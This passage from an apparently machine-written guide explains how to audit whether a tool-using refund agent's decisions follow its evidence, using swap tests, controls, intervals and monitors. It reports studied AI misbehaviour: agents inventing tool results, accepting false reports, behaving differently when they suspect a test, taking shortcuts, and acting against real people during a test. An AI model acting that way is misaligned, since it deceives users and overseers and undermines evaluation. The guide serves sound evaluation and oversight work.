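3. Rerun the agent with nothing changed, to measure random variation.
4. Rerun it with the evidence removed, to get the prior answer.
5. Rerun it with plausible replacement evidence that implies a different, known decision.
6. Score each rerun against the decision that its evidence implies.
7. Report the difference between changed and unchanged runs of the same cases, with an interval that shows how precise it is.

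### Listing the claims

Suppose the refund agent writes, "The account record shows two identical charges, the purchase is within the refund period and the fraud check found no problem, so I have approved the refund." The agent is claiming to have relied on three findings.

| Claim | Evidence | Replacement | Decision it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical charges | Account record | A record with one charge | Refuse |
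| Within the refund period (the purchase was 45 days ago) | Policy page found by a search | A page with a 30-day limit instead of 60 | Refuse |
| No problem found | Result of the fraud check | A flagged account | Pass the case to a person |

The auditor should fill in the last column from the company's rules before running anything. Some claims will have no entry. If the agent adds that it "considered the customer's long history", and no rule connects history to refunds, the auditor can test whether changing the history changes the decision, but can't score the new decision as right or wrong.

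### Whether the evidence arrived

A swap test is pointless if the agent never received the evidence. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents, which used older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. The agents reported a tool's result without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The true rates are probably higher, because the rule that flagged these runs missed about a third of those that a language-model judge flagged.

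Much of the problem came from the harness, the software that runs a model's tool calls and returns the results. A model was supposed to write a call and wait for the result. But the harness didn't make it stop, and if the model went on to write a final answer, the harness accepted the answer without running the call. This explains 462 of the 469 runs in which commercial models made no call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native call format. An auditor should therefore test an agent in the same harness it will be deployed with.

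Skipping the log check can also make an agent look robust. When Gurram planted errors in tool calls, Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose by only 0.6 points. The model had run no tool in 165 of its 175 runs, so there was almost never a call to corrupt. An earlier version of the analysis had wrongly credited it with rejecting 95% of the planted errors.

The evidence must also concern the right charge, as Lin and colleagues require. Reading that one charge was $49.99 doesn't support an agent's decision to refund a different charge, even one for the same amount.

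### Whether it arrived in time

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why the order of events matters. The researchers tested five models as customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, planting errors in the tool results across 120 cases and 1,191 runs. In one kind of case, the agent tried to change a flight booking, and the tool reported success although the booking stayed the same. The agent could find this out by looking up the booking again.

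For each run, the researchers recorded when the agent first saw valid evidence against the planted error and when it first used the false fact, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. To count as valid, the evidence had to:

- come from a source at least as authoritative as the false report
- concern the same booking and the same attempted change
- come from information that the planting had not altered
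- be enough to contradict the error, given what the agent already knew

In the main set of 141 runs with a false report of success, the agent treated the report as true in 101. In 57 of those, it never saw the unchanged booking. In 17 it saw the booking before first relying on the report, and in 27 it saw the booking only afterward. An auditor who said that the agent ignored contrary evidence in all 101 runs would be wrong about 84 of them, because in those the agent had not seen any such evidence when it first relied on the report.

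The models differed greatly in when they looked at the booking again:

| Model | Saw the unchanged booking before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both accepted the false report in every run. DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked, while GPT-5.6 Terra usually checked too late. These results reveal little about how these models treat contrary evidence they have already seen.

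The final message may not show when the evidence came. In 26 of the 27 runs where it came late, the agent had already relied on the false report but no longer endorsed it at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where it came early, the agent still endorsed the report. An auditor has to establish the timing for each run, because it can vary even when the same model repeats the same case. It did so in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, across the three models tested this way.

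The refund agent's log may be enough to answer the question at this point. If the agent approved the refund before the account lookup returned, the approval didn't depend on the record, whatever the agent wrote afterward.

### Rerunning, removing and replacing

An auditor needs to rerun the agent with nothing changed, even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at this setting gave different verdicts on about 15% of tasks. If an auditor swapped the evidence and 15% of the verdicts changed, the swap might have had no effect.

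A second control changes an irrelevant detail, such as the phone number in the account record. Like the no-planting control for citations, it provides a baseline, but this baseline also includes any effect of the edit itself.

For the removal run, the tool should return what it would return in a real outage. The auditor should report the exact text the tool returned, since agents react differently to an error message than to an empty result marked as a success. A masked record can also look strange enough to change the answer by itself.

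The best place to make the swap is the database behind the tools, so that every later lookup agrees with it. He and colleagues compared runs in which another source contradicted the planted error with runs in which they had altered that source to agree. Agents accepted the false report of success in 47 of 56 runs when the other source contradicted it, and in all 56 when it agreed. However, removing every copy of the original fact takes away the agent's chance to notice the error, so a test of whether agents catch bad data needs a different design.

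### Scoring against a known consequence

Gurram's main experiment shows how much the choice of scoring method can matter. After a model wrote its first tool call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, for example by changing London to Manchester in a weather request or swapping one patient's identifier for another's. The tool then returned a normal result about the wrong thing. Gurram paired each of these runs with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, giving 1,085 pairs across seven models.

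A fixed program scored the runs. Because the tools were simulated, the program could recompute the correct results. It passed a run only if the agent had called the right tools with the right arguments, made the right changes, and reported values that the correct results supported. Gurram also scored the same pairs in three other ways:

| Scoring method | Wrong without the change | Wrong with the change | Difference in points (95% interval) |
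|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Majority vote of three language models | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 (−0.2 to 5.6) |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 (1.2 to 8.1) |
| Matching words with a reference | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 (−6.0 to −0.4) |

An auditor who relied on the three language models would have concluded that the tool results hardly affected the answers. In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without errors, the program found a difference of 44.7 points and the language models found 9.6.

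The language models did badly partly because they compared each response with a stored reference that only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether a temperature was correct. Three human annotators who worked from these descriptions had the same trouble. They agreed closely with one another, but their majority disagreed with the program on 18 runs. The recomputed tool results supported the program in 16 of these and were ambiguous in the other two. A language model that could see the correct tool results would probably score much better, although Gurram didn't test this.

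A fixed program can score an agent correctly only if its answer key is correct. The benchmark's stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 checkable tasks, for instance by naming a different product, so Gurram derived the correct calls from the requests. An auditor should check by hand that each replacement record implies the decision in the scoring table.

The scoring also needs more than two outcomes, because an agent can go wrong without following the altered evidence. In 157 of the 286 pairs where only the altered run failed, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In most of the others, it left the task incomplete, refused, or invented a result. For a swap test, an auditor should separately count answers that follow the new evidence, answers that stay the same, and answers that do neither.

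### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor takes 200 refund cases in which the record shows a double charge and the agent approved the refund "based on the account record". She replaces each record with one that shows a single charge, so the company's rule now requires a refusal. The agent refuses in 150 cases, approves again in 40, and does something else in 10, such as asking the customer for more information.

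The agent kept its old answer in 40 of 200 cases, or 20%. A 95% interval shows how far this could be from the true rate. The Wilson interval, which Gurram also uses for proportions, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. Here it runs from 15% to 26%. With 50 cases and the same share, it would run from 11% to 33%.

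The auditor then looks at what the agent did in those 40 cases when the account lookup returned an error:

| With the record removed | Cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent approves | 30 | The customer's message, or habit, is enough for approval |
| The agent doesn't approve | 10 | The agent needs some record to come back, but doesn't go by the number of charges in it |

These two faults probably need different fixes. The auditor should also read the 40 swapped runs, because the agent may have noticed the single charge and explained why it approved anyway. That run is not a bypass, though the approval may still break the company's rule.

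Random variation could explain some of the failures. When the auditor reruns the 200 cases with the original records, the agent approves 192 and doesn't approve 8, so it departs from what the record implies in 4% of unchanged runs. Counting the 10 unclear responses, it does so in 25% of swapped runs, which is 21 percentage points higher.

Because the same 200 cases appear in both sets, the interval depends on the cases that failed in only one set. Suppose that 47 failed only after the swap (b) and 5 failed only without it (c), while 3 failed both times. A simple approximate interval for the difference is

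(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n,

which gives 21 ± 6.4 points, or about 15 to 27. Applied to Gurram's 1,085 pairs, this formula gives 19.0 to 25.1. Gurram's published interval is slightly wider (18.4 to 25.5) because it allows for the same task appearing under several models.

The subtraction is accurate only if random slips are as common after a swap as before. It also doesn't show which of the 40 approvals were slips. To find out, the auditor could rerun each of those swapped cases several times and see which ones the agent approves every time.

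All 200 cases so far test a change from approval to refusal. An agent that refuses whenever anything seems odd would pass every one of them, so the auditor also needs cases that change from refusal to approval. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard. It has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, and the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The agent earns credit only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%.

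### What zero failures would show

Suppose instead that the agent followed the new record in each of 300 independent cases. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so we can rule out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. For n cases with no failures, this limit is approximately 3/n.

At 100,000 refunds a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 decisions that don't follow the record. An audit would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

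The cases have to be independent. If the auditor ran 30 records ten times each and the agent always treated the same record the same way, the 300 runs would count as only 30 independent cases. Zero failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Any such limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample, so an audit of ordinary double charges doesn't show how the agent handles foreign currencies.

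### Actions with real effects and runs that diverge

The worked example requires several hundred reruns, and none of them should issue a real refund. An auditor can sort the agent's tools the way Liu and colleagues sort those in their simulated environments, into tools that look something up, tools that verify a condition, and tools that change something. Tools that only read can work on a copy of the real data, while any tool that changes something needs a simulated version.

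A simulated refund tool should update the copied data as well as return "success". Otherwise, an agent that looks at the account afterward will find no refund, the same contradiction that He and colleagues planted on purpose.

The auditor should score the agent's tool calls along with its final message. In AgentAbstain, agents asked to cancel a flight and book another sometimes canceled the first flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem. The final message sounds cautious, but in a real system the customer would have no flight.

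The test environment also has to keep the agent from reaching real systems. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes what it changed after agents with internet access acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

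A swapped record can lead the agent to make calls that it never made in the original run, and a recording of that run has no results for them. The environment must therefore be able to answer any call the agent might make, and the auditor should compare decisions and actions instead of matching the two runs step by step. Each run should also start from the same data. Gurram could reproduce all 10,396 logged results from successful calls to tools that kept no data between calls, but not those from a calendar that several runs had shared and changed.

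### Evidence that looks doctored

An edited record can contain contradictions that reveal the edit. If the auditor deletes one of two charges but doesn't change the account balance, the totals no longer match. A safer method is to copy the relevant fields from a real record with a single charge, then make the names, dates and totals consistent.

Agents don't always react to such contradictions. In one set of cases, He and colleagues moved the return flight to a date before the outbound flight, and the agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs. In another, they changed the payment type, and the agents accepted the change in 89 of 150 runs, though other details in the same result could refute it. Still, an auditor can't count on a flaw going unnoticed. One way to check the edits is to show a separate model a mix of edited and unedited records and ask which were edited. If the model does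 better than chance, the edits need more work.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that suspects an audit may read its evidence more carefully than it does in normal use, and its log might not show this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that let overseers catch agents' bad behavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

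Awareness of being tested is common in recent models, but its effect is harder to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, where readings of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts from automated behavior tests. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema points out that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

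*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test measured. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect on its scores, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted them substantially, in opposite directions.

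A small experiment on another model seems to conflict with this. peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take shortcuts. Adding a line that called the environment a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hints at the test's purpose, which may explain why it had a large effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement did not. The models may also simply differ, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

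For a faithfulness audit, the main risk is therefore that the agent guesses that someone is checking whether it reads the records. Several precautions help:

- **Use real cases.** Invented customers and overly neat records can give a test away. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests unreleased models on samples of past conversations for this reason.
- **Measure the effect of suspicion.** The auditor can repeat part of the audit with a line saying that it checks whether decisions follow the records. If failures drop sharply, the agent is sensitive to the purpose of the test, and a good result from the ordinary version deserves less trust.
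- **Keep the failures.** An agent's remark that the customer is probably simulated doesn't excuse a bad decision. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

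### Checks for live use

Swapping a real customer's record during a live request could cause a wrong decision about that customer's money, so some parts of the audit have to run only in the test environment.

| Check | Live use | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evidence arrive before the action, and for the right customer? | Yes, on every run | Yes |
| Do the details in each tool call match the request? | Yes, on every run | Yes |
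| Does the decision match what the record implies? | Yes, wherever a fixed rule applies | Yes |
| Does the answer change in an unchanged rerun? | No | Yes |
| Does it change when the evidence is missing or different? | Only where such cases occur naturally | Yes |

The auditor can run the test-environment checks before release and later repeat them on copies of recent real cases.

Live use also provides some natural swap tests, because some customers will claim a double charge when the record shows only one. If the agent approves those refunds and cites the record, an auditor can detect the failure from the log alone. These cases may differ from ordinary ones in other ways, since some of the customers may be dishonest, but they contain no signs of a test that could change the agent's behavior.

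A live check should also do better than withholding answers at random. Gurram tested a simple monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8% by the word-matching method. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced it to 37.1%. On the tasks the fixed program could check, the monitor did worse than random. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, 100 of which had wrong answers in a separate run without the monitor, while a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 with wrong answers.

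The monitor also failed to detect the altered arguments, because those calls ran normally. Gurram suggests comparing the details in each call with the user's request, which would catch a lookup for the wrong city or patient.

Audit results can go out of date when a developer changes the harness, even if the model stays the same. When Lin and colleagues ran five models in two harnesses each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 63.0% of cases correctly in one and 57.5% in the other. After such a change, the auditor should repeat at least a sample of the swaps.
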